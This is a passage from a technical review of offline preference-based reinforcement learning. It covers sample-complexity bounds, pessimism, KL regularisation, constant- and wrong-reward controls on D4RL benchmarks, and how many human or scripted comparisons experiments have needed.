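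The problem disappears if the robot's choice at the second junction doesn't depend on its choice at the first. Some runs then turn right twice, and others differ at only one junction. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that per-step coverage is enough, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the run, if rewards add up over steps and both trajectories come from a single policy that depends only on the current state. Pooled data can violate the second condition. For example, a D4RL medium-expert dataset mixes two policies, so an early action can reveal which policy chose the later ones.

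Zhan and colleagues also define a coverage measure specifically for comparisons. For every reward function the model could represent, they calculate the ratio

$$\frac{\text{mean error in the gap between the target policy and a reference}}{\text{root-mean-square error in the gap between compared trajectories}}$$

and take the largest value, $C_{\text{pref}}$. The reference is usually the recorded behaviour. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the target policy grows with $C_{\text{pref}}^2\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$. In the maze with ten random turns, $C_{\text{pref}}^2$ is 5 if rewards add up over steps, but about 510 if they can depend on the whole run in any way. The assumption that rewards add up therefore reduces the required number of comparisons about a hundredfold in this maze, even before counting the simpler function the program has to fit.

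Information about separate steps remains valuable even with good coverage. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study datasets with one numerical score per run. They prove an upper bound on the number of runs needed that grows with $H^4/\epsilon^2$, while the known lower bound with a reward on every step grows with $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Their upper bound for preferences has the same main dependence on run length and coverage, with extra constants for the preference model.

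Learning can take far more runs when each run is scored only on whether every step succeeded. Ren and Xie show that the number needed can grow with $2^H$, even if $C_{\text{step}}$ is at most 2. Their bound implies at least 262,000 runs for a task of 20 steps. Almost every run fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which step was wrong. Their theorem is about scores, but it suggests that people should judge partial progress as well as whether the robot finished.

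### Pessimism about the reward

A program can avoid relying on rewards that the answers don't determine, although it can't fill in missing coverage. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function that explains the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. They score each policy by its return minus the reference's return, using whichever of these reward functions makes this difference smallest, and choose the policy with the highest score.

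At the junction where every run turns left, the answers fit any combination of rewards between 0 and 1 for the two turns. Without subtracting a reference return, the worst case for either turn is 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer the recorded left turn. Using the return of the recorded behaviour as the reference makes turning left score 0 under every reward function, while turning right can score as low as −1, so the robot turns left. If turning right was actually better, the robot misses an improvement but does no worse than the recordings.

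Pessimism still allows an unusual action when there is enough evidence for it. Suppose one run in a hundred turns right, and people prefer the right turn in 14 of the 20 informative pairs. The estimated gap is 0.85 in favour of right, but two standard errors below that is −0.13, so a cautious robot turns left. If 2,000 random pairs produce 40 informative ones and the same share favours right, the lower limit rises to 0.16 and the robot turns right.

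*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (2022) explains the benefit with a short calculation. Let $J$ be the true expected return of a policy, $\hat J$ its estimated return, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest estimate. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

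The left side is the new policy's regret, its total loss compared with the best policy. The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the amount by which the program overestimates the return of $\hat\pi$. With high probability, a pessimistic estimate doesn't exceed the true return, so this bracket isn't positive either. The regret is then at most the error in the best policy's estimate, so the data need to cover that policy but not every other one.

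More comparisons improve only the estimate of the reward. When the program must also learn how actions change the state, Zhan and colleagues' bound includes a second term for the error in predicting those changes. The guarantee in *OPRIDE* (2026) likewise depends on both the number of questions and the size of the dataset. If the dataset is small, a thousand extra labels may therefore help less than more recordings.

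### Small reward error and high regret

A learned reward can be exactly right for every action the new policy takes and still produce a poor policy. Suppose a robot's true reward is 0.6 for turning left and 1 for turning right, while the learned reward is correct for left but only 0.2 for right. The robot turns left and gets 0.4 less than it could have. For near-optimal behaviour, the learned reward must be accurate for both the chosen policy and the best one.

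A learned reward that is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward on every possible step meets that requirement. Over $H$ steps, the first and last brackets in the calculation above are each at most $H\epsilon$, so the regret is at most $2H\epsilon$. For example, if the error is at most 0.01 per step, the regret over 100 steps is at most 2 points.

A small average error in the learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally common in the data. One is worth 0.9, one is worth 0, and the others are worth 0.5. The learned reward is correct for every route except the worthless one, which it scores as 1. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the learned reward takes the worthless route every time and has a regret of 0.9. Such an error could easily remain after training, because 500 random comparisons have a 37 per cent chance of never including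 that route.

Maximisation makes this kind of failure likely, as it does with overestimated action values. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the last bracketed term is hard to control because the reward error and the chosen policy both depend on the same data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the highest learned reward leaves an expected regret of at least 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons $n$. Their pessimistic method's regret on the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

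Some errors don't matter because they are too small to change which policy scores highest. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed class of models and under certain conditions, expected regret can fall exponentially with the number of comparisons. So the rule that halving the error takes four times as many comparisons is a worst case, and reaching the best policy may take far fewer.

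### What regularisation repairs

A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour. The program maximises

$$\text{expected learned reward} - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the new policy $\pi$ differs from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. For a single choice among options, the solution multiplies each option's reference probability by $e^{\eta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

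If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no option can become more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The penalty therefore limits how much the policy can shift toward options that the data cover poorly. The table shows the penalty applied to the 1,000 routes, with a reference policy that takes each route equally often and earns an average reward of 0.50.

| Penalty | Chance of taking the worthless route | Expected true reward |
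|---|---|---|
| Strong, $\eta = 1$ | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Moderate, $\eta = 10$ | 12% | 0.46 |
| Weak, $\eta = 20$ | 85% | 0.12 |
| None | 100% | 0 |

A strong regularisation penalty prevents most of the damage, but it doesn't correct the error in the learned reward, and it also prevents the robot from favouring the best route. No value of $\eta$ improves on the recorded behaviour here, because the worthless route has a higher learned reward than the best one.

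In theory, regularisation can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes offline results where this number grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, these terms are 100 and 10,000. However, the error is measured against the best policy for the penalised objective, which may be far from the best policy for the true reward. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the bound without pessimism includes a factor of $\eta e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ increases as the penalty weakens, while the pessimistic bound depends on coverage instead. Without pessimism, weakening the penalty to allow a better policy can therefore increase the bound exponentially.

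### Neural networks

These bounds are hard to apply to the networks that most experiments use. In the linear bound, $d$ counts features that stay fixed during training, but a network learns its own features. Replacing $d$ with the network's parameter count makes the bound too loose to be useful. With 100,000 parameters and 500 comparisons, the square root alone is 14, while the reward lies between 0 and 1. Networks nevertheless learn useful rewards from hundreds of comparisons in some experiments, so parameter count must be a poor measure of how much feedback they need.

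Zhan and colleagues allow more general models by replacing $d$ with a measure of how many distinguishable reward functions the model can represent. Their theorem still assumes that one of these functions is exactly right and that the program finds the best fit. Training a network by gradient descent guarantees neither. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so even an exact value for this measure wouldn't give a specific number of comparisons to collect.

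Another assumption is that people's answers follow the chosen preference model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no reward can reproduce the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs people compare. For example, if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, choosing different pairs could change the learned reward even with unlimited answers. More comparisons would then make the estimate more precise, but the learned reward would still partly reflect how the program sampled the questions.

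Pessimism also becomes harder to implement. Finding the worst plausible reward for every policy is computationally hard in general, and Zhu and colleagues note that their version may not work directly with a neural network. They suggest conservative or implicit Q-learning as practical approximations. But neither accounts for errors in the rewards assigned to recorded steps, even where the comparisons barely constrain those rewards.

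## Tests with constant and wrong rewards

The number of comparisons matters only if a better reward leads to a better policy. On several popular benchmarks, an offline agent performs well without any information about the task's reward, so a high score there isn't evidence that it learned anything from people's answers. A simple test is to replace every reward in the dataset with the same number and train the same algorithm again. If this constant-reward control does as well as the learned reward, the comparisons didn't improve the policy.

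### Replacing every reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues ran the control on 17 D4RL tasks. They trained agents on the true rewards, on the dataset's average reward at every step, or on zeros. The table gives the returns for some of the tasks, averaged over three runs, alongside the return of a policy that acts at random.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
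|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On Hopper medium, the constant does slightly better than the true reward. In the medium maze, it does worse than acting at random.

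These numbers come from advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that imitates the recorded actions but gives some of them more weight. The weight is $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and the algorithm only imitates the data. Imitation is enough when the recordings show a robot hopping forward reasonably well, but not when they show movement to random places in a maze.

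A constant reward other than zero can also reveal which runs lasted longer. Suppose every step earns 1, and two recordings pass through the same state. One continues for ten more steps, and the other ends after six when the robot falls. The average return is 8, so with $\beta = 2$ the weights are 2.7 and 0.37, and the agent imitates the longer run about seven times as strongly. This probably explains why using the average reward as the constant worked better than using zero on all five Hopper datasets, where falls end the run. In HalfCheetah, where all runs are equally long, neither constant was consistently better.

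The choice of constant therefore matters for the control. A learned reward with a positive average encourages Hopper to stay upright even if the network learned nothing from people, so a fair control would use the learned reward's average as its constant.

Similar returns with true and constant rewards are less informative when both agents fail. On HalfCheetah expert data, advantage-weighted regression returned 468 with the true reward and 511 with the average reward, while an expert earns about 12,000. The match is more informative for another algorithm, BEAR, which returned 11,329 and 11,269 on the same data. The effect of replacing the true reward with its average also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium-replay data, it lowered the return from 4,138 to 3,935 with advantage-weighted regression, but from 5,603 to 1,145 with conservative Q-learning. A control run with one algorithm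 therefore can't show that a dataset is suitable for testing rewards with another.

### Comparisons on tasks where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues then tested learned rewards on five tasks where constant rewards and the random policy did clearly worse than the true reward. They asked about pairs of segments on which seven reward networks disagreed, and a program supplied the answers. If a fraction $p$ of the networks prefer the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when all seven agree and highest, at 0.24, when they split four to three.

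The maze experiments started with five random pairs and added one chosen pair per round, for a total of 10 comparisons in the U-shaped maze and 15 in the medium one. The HalfCheetah experiments started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round, reaching 200 after 15 rounds. In the table below, 0 is the score of the random policy and 100 is the score of the policy trained on true rewards. The constant-reward column shows the score for the better of the two constants on the same scale.

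| Dataset | Constant reward | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D U-shaped | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze2D medium | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| Traffic merging, random | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| HalfCheetah random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| Kitchen complete | 75 | 80 | 105 |

The mazes and the traffic task provide good evidence that a few comparisons can replace a reward, but the other two tasks provide much less. In HalfCheetah, the scale from 0 to 100 covers returns from −286 to 11, so a score of 114 is a return of about 52. Standing still would earn a return of 0. In the kitchen task, even the true reward scores only 0.3, so the 25 points between random and chosen pairs amount to less than 0.1.

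Choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks, but with three runs each, one bad run can create a gap. An average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs reduces the lead in the medium maze from 15 points to 1. With conservative Q-learning, disagreement did worse than random choice in both mazes. Choosing by disagreement did improve the reward network, but a more accurate reward didn't reliably produce a better policy. After ten rounds in the medium maze, the network ranked 78 per cent of new pairs correctly, against 69 per cent with random pairs.

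In a small study, six people each answered 100 questions about the medium maze. The questions were chosen at random because the networks couldn't retrain quickly enough to choose them during the session. The program then selected 15 of the 600 comparisons. The policy scored 122.6 with comparisons chosen by disagreement and 122.5 with random ones, against 134.6 with the true reward. A constant reward scores at most 34.5 in this maze, so the human answers clearly helped, but choosing them by disagreement rather than at random made almost no difference.

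A constant reward can only produce one behaviour from a given dataset and algorithm, so if a learned reward produces several from the same recordings, that is strong evidence that it works. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of a randomly controlled cart with a hinged pole. Every run lasted 200 steps, so run length contained no information about the task. With preferences for balancing the pole, the trained policy kept it balanced and in view for 111 steps, against 23 in the recordings. With preferences for clockwise spinning, the policy spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, against 71 in the recordings. With preferences for anticlockwise spinning, it spun the pole that way for 190 steps, against 72.

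### Why a wrong reward can still work

Imitation explains why an agent trained with a constant reward can match the recordings, but not why it would surpass them. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can surpass them too. They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning, on 15 D4RL datasets and tasks from Meta-World, with a smaller set of safety tests. Some agents received a reward of zero at every step, some a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and some the true reward with its sign reversed.

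The main comparison covered conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, the decision transformer, and two algorithms with formal guarantees of pessimism, ATAC and PSPI. The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
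| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper medium, an agent trained to maximise the opposite of the true reward still scored far above imitation. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that could lead outside the recordings, now or later, and they call this tendency a survival instinct. If the behaviours that stay within the recordings are mostly good, this avoidance is enough to produce good behaviour.

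A grid world illustrates this. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Plain imitation fails on these recordings, but an agent trained with a pessimistic algorithm reaches the key with all three wrong rewards.

This can happen even with negated rewards, where touching lava earns 1 and reaching the key earns −1. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to leaving the data, the worst possible return if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Touching lava on the fourth step earns $0.9^3 = 0.73$, but the recordings end there, which adds $0.9^4 \times (-10) = -6.56$, for a total of −5.8. Reaching the key on the fourth step gives a total of −0.73, because the agent can then stay within the data, so the agent chooses the key.

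The Hopper recordings have a similar pattern. A fall ends the run, so long runs tend to have high returns, and on Hopper medium the score is almost proportional to the length. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. An agent that tries to stay within the data learns to remain upright.

### A definition of helpful data

Li and colleagues define positive data bias by asking how badly an agent could do if it stayed within the data but maximised the wrong reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. For a wrong reward $\tilde r$, let $\Pi(\tilde r, \delta)$ contain the policies that almost never leave the data and whose return under $\tilde r$ is close to the best possible without leaving it. The small number $\delta$ limits both kinds of error. The data have a positive bias of $1/\epsilon$ for a set of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ if, for every $\delta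 \ge 0$,

$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r,\delta)} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

The bracket is the true return lost by following $\pi$ instead of the best policy. The two maximums select the most harmful reward in the set and the worst policy allowed under it. If the largest possible loss is 5 when $\delta$ is zero, then $\epsilon$ is 5 and the bias is 0.2. If the best policy generated all the data, staying within the data means following that policy, so the bias is infinite for any reward. The bias is also infinite for rewards that differ from the true one only by a potential, because they rank all policies in the same order.

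Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with any reward in the set, even a wrong one, if the bias is large and the data cover the best policy.

In experiments, they estimate the bias from the worst score among the agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0\}}$$

If the optimal score $J^*$ is 100, the estimate from the ATAC scores is about 12 for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. Calculating it requires the true returns of trained policies, so it is useful for checking benchmarks but not for deciding whether a new dataset without rewards is safe to use.

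### Where wrong rewards fail

Every HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so run length doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. On the medium dataset, training with the wrong rewards does about as well as imitation. On the medium-expert dataset, many different policies stay within the data, with scores from 0 to almost 100, and ATAC needs the true reward to find the good ones.

Medium-replay data come from many policies, which gives an agent many ways to survive. On Hopper medium-replay, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. Implicit Q-learning's score fell from 61.0 to between 1.5 and 16.5, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. In the wrong-reward tests, Li and colleagues also removed the final transition from every trajectory that ended in a fall, because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. Removing these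 transitions while keeping the true reward lowered implicit Q-learning's score to 6.1, while ATAC still scored 99.4. ATAC's drop is therefore much better evidence that the reward matters.

The true reward also contributed to the successes. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. Someone with only the wrong reward couldn't choose settings this way.

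### Using the control in studies of human feedback

A method's success with 20 comparisons shows little if a constant reward would have succeeded too. On Walker2d medium-expert, for example, implicit Q-learning scored 106.2 with every reward set to zero. In Gao and colleagues' tests with human answers, policies trained on the learned rewards scored between 91 and 109 on the same dataset. The code and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but these scores are little evidence that the human answers improved the policy.

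A more useful number than the raw score is the share of the available improvement that a learned reward achieves:

$$\frac{\text{learned reward score} - \text{constant reward score}}{\text{true reward score} - \text{constant reward score}}$$

For the six people in the medium maze, this is $(122.6 - 34.5)/(134.6 - 34.5)$, or 88 per cent. On Hopper medium, with advantage-weighted regression, a constant reward beats the true reward, so there is nothing to measure. The true reward also has to succeed, or the task can't show what better feedback would achieve.

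Wide coverage makes this improvement larger, but it also makes the agent more dependent on the reward. With the true reward, ATAC scores higher on Hopper medium-replay than on the less varied Hopper medium (101.5 against 84.8), but it scores lower when every reward is zero (65.7 against 94.0). So when a team has only a few comparisons and doesn't trust the learned reward, narrow recordings of good behaviour may be the better choice, even though they limit how good the policy can become.

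Narrow data can also lead an agent to behave in ways people don't want. If every recording shows a robot cutting close to pedestrians, a pessimistic agent will probably do the same, even if people clearly prefer more distance. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not correct this kind of bias. Removing bad behaviour from the recordings is only a partial fix. When they deleted all unsafe steps from 16 safety datasets and trained ATAC on the rest, the policies stayed within the cost limit on nine of them.

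Some later studies avoid the problem by using different data. Choi and colleagues built new datasets because wrong rewards can do well on D4RL. With a standard reward network and 1,000 scripted comparisons, success rates were 9 per cent for pressing a button and 17 per cent for closing a box, against 88 and 93 per cent with the true reward, so these tasks clearly require a good reward. Drawer opening is harder to interpret because the standard network already reached 96 per cent. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same datasets for the same reason. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly tests on recordings of agents that explored without a task, with 2,000 comparisons. Such data should have little positive bias, though only a control can confirm that for a particular task.

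D4RL is still used. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes its medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, mostly with scripted labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, also use D4RL and compare their learned rewards with the true ones. With 60 scripted comparisons per task, policies trained on the learned rewards did as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true rewards, averaged over 12 tasks. Five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward led to similar policies, although some predicted preferences better than others. Either all the learned rewards were good enough, or the reward hardly mattered on many of the tasks. A constant-reward control can distinguish between these explanations, unlike a comparison with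 the true reward.

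## How many comparisons experiments have needed

In early experiments from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies online using comparisons. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. For Atari games, the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results were more mixed.

Offline studies have used both fewer and more comparisons. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 crowd workers to make 2,000 comparisons on each of 29 tasks. *OPRIDE* trains simulated robot arms with 10 scripted comparisons per task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, need no comparisons for a new task because they reuse those from related tasks, although their policy then learns online.

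| Study | Task | Comparisons and segment length | Labels | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots, online | 700, 1–2 seconds | Human and scripted | Nearly equal to true reward | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Locomotion | 2,000, 200 steps | Crowd | 73 | 82 |
| Yuan and colleagues | AntMaze | 2,000, 200 steps | Crowd | 56 | 57 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Robot hand | 2,000, 50 steps | Crowd | 49 | 59 |
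| Yuan and colleagues | Driving | 2,000, 50 steps | Crowd | 71% success | 70% success |
| *OPRIDE* | Ten robot-arm tasks | 10, 50 steps | Scripted | 67 | Not tested |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | Four-legged robot | 2,000, 25 steps | Scripted | 826 | 619, without fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | Robot arms, online | None on the task, 100 on each of two or three related tasks | Human | Similar to true reward | – |

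The scores use different scales, so they can only be compared within a row. Most of these counts are budgets that researchers chose in advance, so fewer comparisons might have been enough. That is especially likely for locomotion, where scores on several datasets barely depend on the reward. On Walker2d medium-expert, for example, training with crowd labels scored 109, while training with a reward of zero scored 106.

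### Crowd workers and scripts

Yuan and colleagues' workers had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They watched two clips and chose the left one, the right one or "equal". Each worker first studied five examples that an expert had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in pairs with known expert answers, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote instructions that caused confusion.

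They tested these safeguards on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five workers labelled 100 clips under each of three conditions. Adding the examples to the task description improved agreement with the experts, and adding the filter raised it to 98 per cent. However, the instructions left little to personal judgement. Workers were told to prefer a car that finished over one that didn't, and a car that avoided a crash over one that crashed. Otherwise they were to choose the faster car, though they could call a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The 98 per cent therefore measures how well people applied a written rule. Agreement may be much lower on a question such as which robot moves more naturally.

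Yuan and colleagues trained policies on 2,000 crowd labels and on 2,000 scripted labels. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL locomotion datasets for a reward network that sums over steps and one based on Preference Transformer.

| Offline algorithm | True reward | Plain sum, scripted | Plain sum, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
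| Conservative Q-learning | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With implicit Q-learning, it hardly matters who labeled the comparisons. With TD3BC, crowd labels are 23 points worse under one reward network and 8 points better under the other, so unstable training probably explains the gap more than the labelers do. The choice of offline algorithm makes a larger and more consistent difference. With the same crowd labels and plain-sum network, implicit Q-learning scores 73 and conservative Q-learning scores 50.

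Crowd labels sometimes did better than scripted ones. In the left-turn task, the success rate was 70 per cent with crowd labels, 52 per cent with scripted labels and 53 per cent with the "true" reward, a hand-written formula with eight terms. People may have judged progress towards the destination better than the formula did. In the Atari game Breakout, crowd labels scored 33.5 and scripted labels 3.0, though the true reward scored 79.9. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scripts are short-sighted, which fits the earlier evidence that people consider where a segment is heading. The two kinds of label performed about equally in Boxing, Enduro and Pong. Every average comes from only three training runs.

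Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, human answers worked as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse. Human answers often worked only about as well as 40 per cent fewer scripted ones.

### Where additional comparisons stop helping

*OPRIDE* varies the number of scripted comparisons from 1 to 100 on four robot-arm tasks. The table also includes the better score from two rewards that contain no information about the task: zero at every step and a random number at every step.

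| Task | Uninformative reward | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 46.1 | 13.2 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 7.6 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Disassembling | 16.8 | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| Pushing | 57.5 | 1.2 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

All four curves are nearly flat after 30 comparisons. The next 70 add less than 3 points on any task. The only fall is on the coffee cup task, from 57.6 at 13 comparisons to 55.3 at 20, and it is small enough to be chance.

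On the pushing task, the score rises from 1.2 to 50.9 between 1 and 10 comparisons, but an agent with a reward of zero reaches 57.5 on the same data. The 1.2 is the score of a plain imitation baseline, so much of the gain may come from switching to offline reinforcement learning rather than from the comparisons. On this task, comparisons clearly help only when there are 20 or more. On the coffee cup task, 10 comparisons already do far better than an uninformative reward.

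It isn't clear what limits performance after the curves flatten. Disassembling levels off at 38, but without a run on the true reward, we can't tell whether the learned reward is still poor or the recordings don't allow anything better.

When a program picks pairs at random, scores can keep improving with many more labels. Yuan and colleagues collected fresh sets of 100 crowd labels for Hopper medium-replay. Implicit Q-learning scored 43 with random pairs and 63 with pairs on which reward networks' predictions disagreed, but 87 with the full set of 2,000 labels. The same test on AntMaze is harder to use because two of its three scores, along with their spreads, are identical to ones in the main results for 2,000 labels.

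AntMaze does allow a rough comparison between two studies that use the same datasets and implicit Q-learning. *OPRIDE* averages 57 with 10 scripted comparisons, while Yuan and colleagues averaged 56 with 2,000 crowd comparisons and 57 with the true reward. The reward matters on AntMaze, since choosing 10 pairs by reward disagreement gave an average of only 27. A few well-chosen comparisons may therefore be enough on this benchmark, although the two studies' settings differ.

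Performance declines more gradually with fewer comparisons in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, whose method first learns how the environment behaves from recordings without rewards. On the four-legged robot, cutting the number of scripted comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowers the average return by only about 10 per cent. The decline is also gradual on a two-legged walker. With 2,000 comparisons, the method is slightly ahead of one competitor that uses true rewards (an average return of 699 against 689) but behind another (720). Below 500 comparisons, it falls slightly behind the first as well.

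### Segments, errors and recordings

Two studies with 2,000 comparisons each may have shown people very different amounts of behaviour. If every comparison uses two new segments of 200 steps, people see 800,000 steps. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* tests this setup and another in which the 2,000 comparisons use only 400 segments of 25 steps. In the second setup, people would see 10,000 distinct steps, and each segment would appear in ten comparisons on average.

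Across 16 simulated tasks, the average return is 701 with the larger set and 668 with the smaller one. The smaller set contains one-eightieth as much labelled behaviour, and its return is about 5 per cent lower. The drop is largest when a point has to reach a particular room in a maze (from 571 to 501), perhaps because few of the 400 short segments show the right room. On the running robot, the smaller set does slightly better. Segment length and the number of segments change together in this test, but length made little difference in a separate check on the walker.

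The curve for the four-legged robot uses the smaller arrangement. With 200 comparisons among 400 segments, each segment appears about once on average. Most of the other 1,800 comparisons therefore repeat segments in new pairings, which helps explain why they add so little.

Labelling errors also increase the number of answers needed. If a program flips 20 per cent of answers at random, a true preference of 60 to 40 looks like 56 to 44. The difference from an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many answers. In the tests with scripted errors, the reward-free method's performance declined only gradually, and at a 20 per cent error rate it still beat competitors that learned from clean labels.

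The unlabelled recordings limit the return a method can reach, however many comparisons it is given. In the point maze, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports a return of 927 for the top-left goal and 6 for the bottom-right goal, with 2,000 comparisons for each. The recordings contain few visits to the bottom-right room. Methods that used the true reward also did badly there, with returns of at most 236.

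The recorded data can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. The robot-arm datasets in *OPRIDE* contain 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 come from a competent but noisy controller. The other 950 come from the same controller taking random actions 80 per cent of the time. The comparisons are mostly needed to identify the good behaviour already in the data, which may be why 30 can be enough. People would probably have to make more comparisons if the dataset contained many competent trajectories that differed only in style.

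### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Researchers usually choose informative pairs by looking for disagreement between reward networks, as Shin and colleagues did. This can waste questions on behaviour that no good policy would show. Suppose two actions end the run immediately, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1, while two others lead to a state with a high return. The networks' predictions differ most for the first two actions, but the best policy takes neither, so learning which is better doesn't change that policy.

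*OPRIDE* looks for disagreement about value instead. The program trains two reward networks on the answers so far and then a value function for each, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It asks about the two segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for which this quantity is largest:

$$\Big|\big[V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\big] - \big[V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\big]\Big|$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives the two segments values of 8 and 5, while $V_2$ gives them 4 and 6. The result is $(8-4)-(5-6)=5$, and the two functions rank the segments differently. If $V_2$ instead gave them 4 and 1, its values would be 4 lower than those of $V_1$ on both segments, but both functions would rate the first segment 3 points higher than the second. The result would be 0, so the program would not use a question on this pair.

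With 10 comparisons and otherwise identical training, the average score on seven robot-arm tasks was 58 when pairs were chosen at random, 57 when they were chosen by reward disagreement and 83 when they were chosen by value disagreement. Almost two thirds of the gain over random pairs comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. In a human test, 15 people each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and the method scored higher than four alternatives on every game. The test didn't include a version of the method with random pairs, so it doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

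This approach adds computation and waiting time. The program updates its value functions after every answer, with 10,000 training steps for the first question, 20,000 for the second and so on. Ten questions need 550,000 steps. If the schedule continued, 100 questions would need about 50 million. The questions also have to come one after another, so crowd workers can't answer them at the same time.

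Sim-OPRL, another offline method, has people compare trajectories simulated by a learned model of the environment, so it can collect useful comparisons that the recorded data lacks. The method is optimistic about uncertain rewards, so it selects trajectories from policies that might be the best, but it is pessimistic wherever the recorded data gives the simulation little support. However, somebody has to turn the simulated states into something a person can judge, and an answer is of little use if the real robot would have moved differently.

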